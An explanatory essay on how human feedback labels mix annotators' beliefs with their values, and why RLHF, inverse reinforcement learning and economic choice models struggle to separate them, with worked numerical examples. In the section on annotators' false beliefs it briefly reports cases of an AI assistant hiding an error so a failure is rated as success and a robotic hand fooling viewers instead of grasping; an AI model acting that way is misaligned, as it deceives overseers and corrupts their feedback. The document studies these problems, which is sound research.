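# Separating what people believe from what they value in human feedback data

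## How a choice or rating combines beliefs and preferences

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems train them partly on human judgements. A person marks the better of two answers to the same question, or gives a single answer a thumbs-up, and the company uses many of these marks to steer the system towards answers people favour. Each mark depends on both what the person values, such as getting well or saving time, and what the person believes, such as that the treatment works or that the answer is accurate. The mark records only which answer the person favoured, not why, so a developer who treats it purely as evidence of values can end up training a system to act on someone's mistaken belief.

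The usual way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls the dominant method of its kind. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, annotators compare or rate a language model's outputs. Second, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements by scoring any answer to a prompt. Third, an algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. In this last step, the reward model scores answers that no annotator has seen, so whatever influenced the annotators' labels also influences its scores. Direct preference optimisation, an increasingly popular alternative, trains on the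 comparisons directly, without a reward model, but the same influences still reach the trained model through the labels.

### Preference, belief and expected utility

AI researchers often use "preference" for the label itself, while philosophers use it for an attitude. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a person's subjective, comparative evaluation of one thing against another. To separate values from beliefs, we need to use the word more narrowly, for how a person ranks outcomes when she takes it as given what each outcome is. For example, she might rather recover after a week of nausea than stay ill without the nausea. A belief is what she takes to be true or likely, including what an action will lead to.

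Expected utility theory is the standard account of how the two combine. Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if she performs the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

When P stands for the person's own degrees of belief, the formula takes beliefs and preferences as separate inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps her dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home means getting wet (worth 0) or walking dry and unencumbered (worth 10). Taking it scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If her probability of rain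 falls to 0.4, leaving it scores 6, so she leaves it even though her preferences haven't changed. She would also leave it if the probability stayed at 0.6 but the utilities were 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and unencumbered. Her ranking of the outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it 4. An observer who saw only that she left the umbrella couldn't tell which of these changes explained it.

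Beliefs affect preferences because people value most things for their effects. Someone who thinks fluoride prevents cavities may prefer fluoride toothpaste, and if she stops believing it, she may well lose that preference even though she dislikes cavities as much as before. More generally, if she would rather have X with Y than X without Y, then X becomes more attractive to her as she grows more confident that X brings Y. Most of what annotators rate is also valued for its effects, including medical advice, computer code, and plans for paying off a debt, though jokes are perhaps an exception. Similarly, according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), students' preferences about their own education can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and correcting the theories changes the preferences.

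Philosophers of economics have used this point against revealed preference theory, which in its strongest form holds that preferences are just patterns in what people choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later choices badly. Consumer theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that buyers know all they need to about what they are buying. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF's roots to revealed preference theory, but the assumption seems much less plausible for RLHF, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

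Expected utility theory wrongly predicts what people do in many real situations, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that reward functions can represent human values at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a harder problem for separating beliefs from values, which is that many annotation responses may express no real preference and so leave nothing to separate. This seems less of a worry when the annotator clearly wants something, such as a cure, and is judging which answer would get it.

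### Two annotators with the same label

People are not perfectly consistent, so reward modelling works with the probability of a choice. The common formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write in its logistic form:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r is the score, or reward, of each answer. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. Many researchers also multiply the difference by a sensitivity parameter β, as in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). An annotator with a large β nearly always picks the higher-scoring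 option, while one with a β near zero chooses almost at random.

Suppose two annotators compare advice A with advice B, which recommend treatments A and B for the same illness. Treatment A works with probability 0.3 and treatment B with probability 0.7. Both annotators choose according to the logistic formula, with β = 5 and expected utility as the score.

Annotator 1 cares only about recovery, which she values at 1, but she wrongly thinks A works with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. Annotator 2 knows the correct probabilities and also values recovery at 1, but he finds treatment B very inconvenient and subtracts 0.8 from its value whether or not it works.

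| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that A works | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Believed chance that B works | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Cost of B's inconvenience | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility of B | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| A's lead over B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of choosing A | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of choosing A once told the true figures | 12% | 88% |

For both annotators, multiplying A's lead of 0.4 by 5 gives 2, which the logistic function converts to an 88% chance of choosing A. If both are told the true success rates, annotator 1's lead for A becomes a deficit of 0.4, and her chance of choosing A falls to 12%. Annotator 2 already knew the rates, so the chance of that annotator choosing A stays at 88%.

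A reward model trained only on their labels has to treat the two annotators alike, so it will score A above B and steer the chatbot towards A. This is the right result for annotator 2, but annotator 1, who wants only to recover, ends up with a 30% chance of recovery instead of 70%. Switching the chatbot to B would help her and make him worse off by the same amount on his own scale. Collecting another thousand labels on this pair would only make the 88% estimate more precise, and there are proofs that more varied choices do not solve the problem either unless the analyst adds assumptions.

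The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that utilities like those in the table compare options for a single person, and that comparing them between people takes further assumptions. The two 1s for recovery therefore do not mean that both annotators want equally strongly to get well.

The difference between the two annotators also affects how a developer should handle disagreement between annotators. Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence about some fact from annotators who have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system behaves. Annotators who supply evidence need to know the subject, and agreement between them is a sign of quality. When annotators act as representatives, there may be no correct answer to agree on. Annotator 1's label is bad evidence about medicine, so a doctor could reasonably overrule it. But a doctor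 who overruled annotator 2 would be telling him how much inconvenience he ought to mind. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each according to the role it calls for. Here, that would mean asking separate questions about effectiveness and burden.

### When consequences arrive in stages

For a robot, a board game or an AI agent that works through a long task, one choice leads to another. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) for how good it is to take action a in state s, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and the dynamics p(s′ | s, a), which are the probabilities of moving to each next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement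 Learning*, give Bellman's equation for V(s), the best total reward that a decision maker can expect from state s onwards:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is expected utility again, applied one step at a time. Here r represents a person's preferences and p represents her beliefs, because she can plan only with the dynamics she believes in, which may not be the true ones. Chatbot training normally uses a simplified version in which, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and each prompt is independent of the rest. This version has no next state and therefore no p, so Annotator 1's false belief about what happens to patients on treatment A can only be represented as part of the reward.

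Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Economists independently developed much the same mathematics, which they call dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A recovered reward function can guide behaviour in situations the data never covered, which is its advantage over simply copying what people do. But inferring it requires an assumption about what people believed. Suppose a driver always avoids a certain bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed. An algorithm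 built on the assumption that she knows the roads will infer that she dislikes the bridge, and may then keep her off other bridges like it.

### Three kinds of belief in feedback

Suppose a programmer gives a thumbs-up to an AI agent's bug fix. She may be relying on a belief about how the world works (this software library can handle heavy traffic), a belief about what the AI did (it ran the tests) and a belief about what the AI will do next (it will replace the temporary patch tomorrow). She can be right about any one of these and wrong about the others. Correcting each belief takes different information, since checking a fact about the library won't tell her whether the tests ran.

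Some of the beliefs that affect a choice are about plain facts. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second answer. An annotator who cared just as much about accuracy but had missed the change of president would presumably have chosen the first. Beliefs about cause and effect also affect choices. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who watches a robot on a grid and wants it to reach a treasure quickly. If she thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she prefers the path that goes left. If she thinks the left side is a dead end, she prefers the other path, though her goal is the same. In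 their chess example, a person may keep choosing games in which the opponent loses the queen, but only because she expects this to lead to a win. A learner could mistake that belief for a value and conclude that she likes capturing queens for its own sake.

Annotators can form false beliefs about what the AI did when they see only part of the record. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software, runs into an error and hides the error message. A user who takes the clean log as a sign of success rates this hidden failure above one that the assistant shows openly. To model this, Lang and colleagues keep the logistic formula but replace the true value of what happened with the value the annotator expects, given what she saw. Amodei and colleagues reported a real case in 2017, in which a simulated robotic hand was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people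 who watched two-dimensional images. As Casper and colleagues recount it, the hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike on the screen. Annotators can also miss errors when they have access to everything they need to judge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

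An annotator's choice can also depend on what she believes the AI will do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road well away from it. The annotator watches one clip of each, and nothing goes wrong in either. Whether she should favour the short road depends on how well the car will drive after training. The short road saves time if the car can reproduce the clip perfectly, but a slightly clumsy car will go over the edge. An annotator who favours the short road because she overestimates the car's skill therefore helps cause the crash.

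Forecasts of this sort can mix two of the three kinds. Marklund and Van Roy represent an annotator's picture of the future by the dynamics she believes in and the policy she expects the AI to follow. An error in either one can reverse her choice. For example, someone who picks the long road may think that the cliff edge is crumbling or that the car cannot steer.

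## What choices alone can reveal

Economists say that data identify a quantity when an unlimited amount of that data would fix it uniquely. A theorem in the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) appears to show that choices identify both a person's beliefs and her preferences. Savage considered acts, each of which yields some outcome in every possible state of the world. If a person's choices between acts obey his seven postulates, she chooses as though she maximises expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits her choices. The choices also fix her utilities, apart from where zero lies and how big a unit is.

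If someone would rather win £100 if it rains than £100 if it stays dry, Savage infers that she thinks rain is more likely. That follows only if £100 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather stake a prize on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him if she died. From this preference, Savage would wrongly infer that the man thinks his wife is more likely to survive than to die.

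Economists call utilities like this man's state-dependent. A little algebra shows why choices can't rule them out. The score of an act is its expected utility, Σ P(s) × u(s, x), where x is the outcome the act yields in state s. Now multiply the utilities in each state by some positive number k(s) and divide that state's probability by the same number:

u\*(s, x) = k(s) × u(s, x)

P\*(s) = P(s) / (k(s) × Z)

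Z is the sum of P(s)/k(s) over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The k's cancel, so every act's new score is its old score divided by Z, and the ranking of acts stays the same. If choices are noisy, also multiplying u\* by Z keeps the choice probabilities the same.

Two homeowners are deciding whether to buy flood insurance. The first thinks a flood has a 50% chance, and an extra pound is worth the same to her whether or not it comes. The second puts the chance at 20%, but a pound after a flood would be worth four times as much to him as a pound in a dry year. Multiplying probability by value, she gives a pound in either case a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. He gives a pound a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 after a flood and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in a dry year. So both will buy a small policy if, and only if, its net payout after a flood exceeds its premium. If the true risk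 is 20%, learning this from a leaflet would change her mind about many policies but wouldn't change his choices.

One reply is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that £100 as a widower counts as a different outcome from £100 as a husband. But Savage's proof requires choices among acts that attach any outcome to any state, including an act that leaves the man a widower in the state where his wife lives, which nobody can offer him. The ambiguity also matters for ordinary feedback. An annotator who prefers the answer with more warnings may think the danger is likely, or may think it is unlikely but dread it.

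### Sequences of choices

Sequences look more promising than single bets, because each step shows where a person is willing to go now to get something later. Economics and IRL both start, as Rawat and Rust set out, from action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the quantity in brackets in Bellman's equation, worked out with the dynamics the person believes in:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

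She then chooses by the softmax rule, which extends the logistic formula to any number of actions:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ over b of exp Q(s, b)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and V(s) is now log Σ exp Q(s, b), a smoothed version of the maximum in Bellman's equation. In the economists' models, her choices look random because her tastes fluctuate from moment to moment in ways the analyst can't see, though she always takes the best action given those tastes. In much of IRL, her choices are random because she gets a bonus for varying her behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with the usual scaling both explanations lead to the same equations, so no record of behaviour could show which is correct.

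To see what behaviour does reveal, take logarithms of the softmax rule for two actions and subtract:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The left side is data. The right side contains only differences, so the analyst learns how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of that gap comes from the immediate reward and how much from what the person choosing expects later.

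This leaves room for any beliefs at all. Take any Q values with the right differences, work out V from them, pick any dynamics P′, and define

r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P′(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A person who has the reward function r′ and believes the dynamics are P′ gives each action the value r′(s, a) + γ Σ P′(s′ | s, a) V(s′), which equals Q(s, a) by the definition of r′. Kang shows that a reward function and dynamics together allow only one set of action values, so these must be hers, and she behaves exactly like the original person in every state. Kang uses the same formula to recover a reward when the analyst knows the dynamics, but the algebra holds even if the dynamics are false.

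The driver who avoids a bridge can get home through a tunnel, which is always open, or over the bridge, which she takes on 12% of her trips. Under the softmax rule, the bridge's action value is therefore 2 lower than the tunnel's. Suppose the analyst somehow knows that getting home is worth 10 to her, getting stuck is worth 0, and she neither likes nor dislikes driving through the tunnel. With no discounting, the tunnel's value is 10 and the bridge's is 8. The reward the analyst infers for driving over the bridge still depends on how likely the driver thinks the bridge is to be open.

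| Her chance that the bridge is open | Inferred reward for crossing it | Chance she takes it once she learns it is always open |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 − 10 = −2 | 12% |
| 80% | 8 − 8 = 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 8 − 5 = +3 | 95% |

All three drivers take the bridge 12% of the time today. One dislikes it, one doesn't care, and one loves the view and wrongly expects to get stuck.

The analyst in this example had a lot of help. In general, as Rawat and Rust point out, the unknowns far outnumber the data. With 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, two for each state. The reward function has 30 entries and the believed dynamics have 270 free ones, and the discount factor may also be unknown.

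Even an analyst who knew her beliefs exactly could not recover the reward. Rust proved a version of this in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out the extent of the ambiguity in 2002. As Kang restates the result, two reward functions produce the same behaviour under the same dynamics if and only if they differ by a term of the form

Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

where Φ, called a potential, assigns a number to each state. The person receives Φ(s) in each state and pays back the discounted potential of the next one. Over a whole run these payments cancel on average, except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. A thrill at capturing the opponent's queen, followed by a suitably discounted pang when the game ends, would leave a chess player's moves exactly as they were. Computer scientists know the trick as potential-based reward shaping, after a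 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, and use it to give a learning system hints without changing what it should learn to do.

This ambiguity is sometimes harmless when the person's beliefs are right. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that an analyst can use log π(a | s) as a stand-in for the reward. It is usually the wrong reward, but it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, because the error is a potential term that adds the same amount to both. The error cancels only if the dynamics the person plans with are the ones that produce the results. For the driver, the stand-in puts the bridge 2 behind the tunnel. Since the bridge is always open, that is correct in the first row of the table and wrong in the other two.

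### Does simplicity help?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, isn't enough to infer a person's preferences from her behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, and ask which pairs would produce what she does. They don't assume that she pursues her goals sensibly given her beliefs.

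Some of the pairs are absurd. She might want nothing and have a planner that just lists what she does in each situation. She might value each of her actions for its own sake and plan perfectly. Or she might hate each of those actions and plan perfectly to get the outcome she values least. All three pairs reproduce her behaviour in every environment, so watching her in new environments can't eliminate them.

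The absurd pairs are also simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and each absurd pair needs only a program for that behaviour plus a few extra lines. The absurd pairs are therefore at most a small fixed amount more complex than the simplest possible explanation. The explanation we want, which separates her real goals from her real biases, contains more information about her than her behaviour does and is probably longer.

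The fixed overhead is a weak point in this argument. It depends on the programming language, and the theorem doesn't show that an absurd pair is shorter than the sensible one for any real person. The theorem still shows that an analyst can't rely on simplicity to identify the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. Fairly modest assumptions may help a lot. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, the analyst can rule out the explanation that the woman wants to be miserable. If different people plan in roughly the same way, the planner can't be a list of actions that ignores the reward, because then everyone would behave alike. And if people mostly care about outcomes, the analyst can discard the reward function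 that gives a high reward to whatever she does.

These assumptions help much less with the three drivers, who all plan sensibly given what they believe. Only the assumption about outcomes separates them, and it does so by ruling out a dislike of driving over bridges, which some people have.

### What restores identification, and what it costs

Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective probabilities match the true ones. The analyst estimates the dynamics from records of what happened and treats the estimates as what people believed. This can be reasonable for people who have done the same thing many times or can learn from those who did it before them. But *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) recounts Charles Manski's point that learning from an earlier cohort fails if conditions have changed since,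 or if people can't see that cohort's full history. The problem for feedback data is more basic, because an analyst who assumes that annotators believe the truth will count all their mistakes as preferences.

Rational expectations also leave the potential undetermined, so economists usually add an anchor, an action whose reward they take as known in every state. In Rust's study of when a bus depot replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement. If the anchor action a₀ has reward 0, the equations above give

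V(s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀ | s)

The reward function no longer appears in the equation, so the analyst can solve for V, then find the action values, and finally the rewards of all the other actions.

Economists disagree about how much an anchor assumes. Kang calls it a normalisation, which does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) argues in effect that an anchor is harmless in one-off choices but not in sequences of choices. The paper cites work by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki on firms entering and leaving a market. In that work, a wrong anchor did not bias predictions about a known change in profits, such as a fixed subsidy, but it could reverse the sign of the predicted effect of a change in dynamics. This seems decisive for separating beliefs from preferences,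 because correcting someone's false belief changes the dynamics she plans with.

IRL researchers have more often tried to learn the split between reward and potential. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, trains a network to tell an expert's moves from an imitator's. It builds the network's score from a reward part and a potential part, in the hope that the reward part will carry over to new situations. In one test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, and it learned to crawl using the reward recovered by adversarial IRL, while a robot trained by a rival method failed completely. But Kang shows that even perfect training determines only the total score, which equals log π(a | s) and so adds no information to the choice frequencies. The split is unique only under extra conditions, including that rewards depend on the state alone and that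 each action always has the same result in a given state.

The two fields are now borrowing from each other. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. It uses adversarial IRL with neural networks that take in the chapter text, but for identification it relies on an economist's assumption that a reader who quits the story gets 0 from it thereafter. Methods like this are "model-free", meaning that the analyst trains directly on recorded transitions without writing down the dynamics. Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still make an assumption about what readers expect, because they use the chapter that actually came next in place of whatever the reader thought would come next. They add that researchers have done relatively little to adapt either field's methods to people who plan badly or believe false things, or to tell bad planning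 from false beliefs.

Analysts can also start from known payoffs and infer beliefs. Economists who studied professional tennis did this by assuming that a server wants to win the game. In the bridge example, an analyst who knew that the driver was indifferent between roads could infer her 80% directly. With more states, the data are again insufficient because 20 numbers can't determine 270 probabilities, so the analyst has to assume that beliefs follow some simple pattern.

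Knowing the payoffs also tells an observer little about how a person would choose in situations they haven't faced. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. The observer knows the payoffs, and the system is right about how both treatments affect ordinary patients. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different sets of beliefs about the treatments fit all the earlier data perfectly. Under one, the system expects the first treatment to work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, it expects 80% and 40%, so it would prescribe the first treatment instead of the second.

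Watching the same person in several environments also helps. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify the reward function up to a constant. With limited data, the estimate can still have large errors if the environments are nearly alike. A more serious problem is that the analyst must know what the person believes in both environments. If the driver underestimates how likely bridges are to be open everywhere, observing her in another city will produce the same wrong answer. Telling her that the bridge is open would serve as a second environment if she believes it, as the last column of the table shows.

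All these approaches assume that the analyst knows either the beliefs or the payoffs in advance. An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, show that an analyst can sometimes recover both from choices. Their main idea applies to decisions with a final date, such as work before retirement. Suppose a person's payoffs and beliefs stay the same from year to year. Her choices may still change, because the years ahead of her are running out. Write L_t(s) for the logarithm of how many times likelier she is to take action a than action b in year t. Then

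L_t(s) = r(s, a) − r(s, b) + γ Σ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, b)] V_{t+1}(s′)

Subtracting one year's equation from the next removes the rewards, since they haven't changed. The resulting equation relates the change in her choices to her beliefs P′ and the change in V, which can also be written in terms of choice probabilities and beliefs. With enough years, and enough variation between them, the analyst has enough equations to solve for the beliefs and then the rewards.

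In the 2018 working paper, An and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks to taste, and that people never learn. If someone's taste for work changes as she ages, an analyst using the method will attribute the change to her beliefs. When there is no final date, choices don't shift from year to year, so the analyst needs another source of variation. An and colleagues use an extra variable that enters the payoff linearly and whose movements the person forecasts by a rule the analyst knows. This condition is related to an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects payoffs or expectations but not both. The working paper describes its condition as less restrictive, while Aguirregabiria and colleagues stress that it reintroduces the assumption of rational expectations for one variable.

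An and colleagues applied the method to American survey data on whether women worked, sorting households into low, middle and high income. The estimates implied that people on low incomes were too optimistic about their income rising. The model predicted that with accurate expectations, women on low and middle incomes would work more and women on high incomes less. In simulations where the researchers knew the true answer, their estimator did well with moderate sample sizes, while a standard analysis that assumed rational expectations misestimated the payoffs. But the simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, and nobody can check from the women's choices alone whether their behaviour did. The method is even harder to apply to an annotator comparing two chatbot answers, because she makes separate judgements with no final date approaching and may well learn as she goes.

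An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can still report a range. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the common practice of picking one reward function that fits and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the least bad worst case, and reporting how bad that case is. If the driver might hold any belief from certainty that the bridge is open to certainty that it is closed, the reward for crossing is between −2 and 8. The safest single estimate is 3, which could be wrong by as much as 5. If the analyst could establish that she gives the bridge at least a 60% chance of being open, the range would shrink to between −2 and 2, and the worst error to 2.

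The analyst can answer some questions without the range. If the city charged a toll worth 1 to her for crossing, all three drivers in the table would cut their use of the bridge from 12% to 5%, so the analyst could predict her response without knowing which driver she was.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Developers usually pool the judgements of many annotators. Annotators can agree on a label because their differences in belief and in preference cancel, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is sound or that pooling has removed individual mistakes. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016).

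Suppose two annotators who live in the same town are rating answers to a question about its traffic. Answer A recommends building a bypass and answer B recommends leaving the roads alone. The first annotator runs a shop and wants more visitors in the centre. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a bypass would bring them, by making the streets more pleasant, and a 20% chance that it would drive them away. The second annotator wants a quiet centre and thinks there is a 20% chance that a bypass would bring more visitors. Each counts the outcome they want as 1, the opposite as −1, and no change as 0.

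| | Shopkeeper | Resident who wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Value of more visitors | 1 | −1 |
| Value of fewer visitors | −1 | 1 |
| Believed chance that a bypass brings more | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of B | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of choosing A (β = 5) | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of choosing A if both learn the true chance is 0.7 | 88% | 12% |

A developer who kept only the comparisons on which annotators agree would keep this one, even though these two annotators could not both favour A if they held the same beliefs about the facts. If both believed that a bypass had a probability q of bringing more visitors, A would be worth 2q − 1 to the shopkeeper and 1 − 2q to the other annotator, so it could not have a positive value for both.

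The case is awkward for the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Both annotators would vote for the bypass, which gives the principle obvious appeal here, but each would do so expecting a result that the other expects not to happen. If the number of visitors changes, one of them will get the opposite of what they wanted. Mongin thought that this kind of unanimity doesn't have the authority the principle gives it.

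In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the principle only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that a society that follows this rule and maximises expected utility must take separate weighted averages of people's beliefs and of their utilities. With equal weights, the two annotators have an average belief of 0.5 and an average utility of 0 for every outcome. The bypass then scores 0, the same as leaving the roads alone, even though both annotators chose the bypass. To calculate this, the developer would need to know each annotator's probabilities and utilities separately, which the two labels for A don't provide.

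## Comparisons that depend on what the annotator expects to happen next

Someone watching a driver sees only which roads she takes, whereas an annotator comparing two clips of a robot also sees where each action led and can say which result she prefers. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may therefore require weaker assumptions with these comparisons than with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behavior. But a clip usually stops before the robot finishes its task, so the annotator's choice also depends on what she expects to happen next.

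A clip like this is a partial trajectory, a finite sequence of states and actions from a starting state s₀ to an end state s_T. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how people score a clip. In all three, the annotator then chooses between two clips according to the logistic formula. The versions below omit discounting.

| Model | Score of a clip (sums run from t = 0 to T − 1) | What the annotator judges |
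|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | What happened in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)] | How close each decision came to the best one available |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | What happened, plus what she expects to follow |

Most work on learning from clips has assumed partial return, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. It has an obvious flaw. A car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet has a higher partial return than a car that has just escaped the wall with a scrape. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to argue for cumulative advantage, whose negative they call regret. Q\* and V\* are the best totals available after an action and from a state. If each action has a predictable result, the sum simplifies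 to

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀)

so the annotator gives credit for improving on the starting position. In the bootstrapped return, which Marklund and Van Roy propose, V is the annotator's own estimate of future reward, and it may be wrong.

### What a false belief does under each model

A smaller version of the treasure grid from the first section shows the difference. It is a single row of eight cells, with the treasure in cell 8 and the robot starting in cell 2. The reward is 10 for reaching the treasure and -1 for each step. Clip A shows the robot moving one step left, to cell 1, and clip B shows it moving two steps right, to cell 4. Ben knows that the row has a wall at each end. Ana thinks it wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left comes out in cell 8.

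| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, Ana or Ben | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Cumulative advantage, Ana | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Cumulative advantage, Ben | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return, Ana | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 6 = 4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return, Ben | −1 + 3 = 2 | −2 + 6 = 4 | 12% |

Under partial return, Ana and Ben would both favour clip A only because it is shorter. Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices as each other here, because both clips start in cell 2, so the value of the starting cell cancels. But a developer would draw different conclusions about what Ana wants depending on which of the two they assumed.

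A developer who assumes partial return has to explain Ana's choice with something in the clip, so he will conclude that she likes the left end of the row and will train the robot to go there.

A developer who assumes cumulative advantage learns which move Ana thinks is best in each cell. In cell 1, she thinks moving left is best and moving right is worse by 2. The developer knows about the wall and assumes Ana does too, so he looks for a reward function that makes pushing against the wall a good idea. A robot trained on that reward pushes against the wall forever, losing 1 per step by Ana's own standards.

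A developer who assumes bootstrapped return can attribute Ana's mistake to V, which gives cell 1 a value of 9. With enough varied comparisons, he finds that her reward is 10 for the treasure and −1 per step, the same as Ben's. He can then discard V, plan with the real layout, and send the robot right.

### How people chose in an experiment

To test whether people take the future into account, Knox and colleagues had them compare three-move clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and every move used fuel. Participants first learned the rules by driving the van. Of 143 people, the researchers dropped 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons.

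The researchers compared the models by average log loss, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.693. The loss was 0.620 for partial return and 0.573 for regret. A flexible model that weighted the parts of the score separately did best, at 0.548. Its weights were 0.94 on the value of the end state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state, relative to 1 on the reward within the clip.

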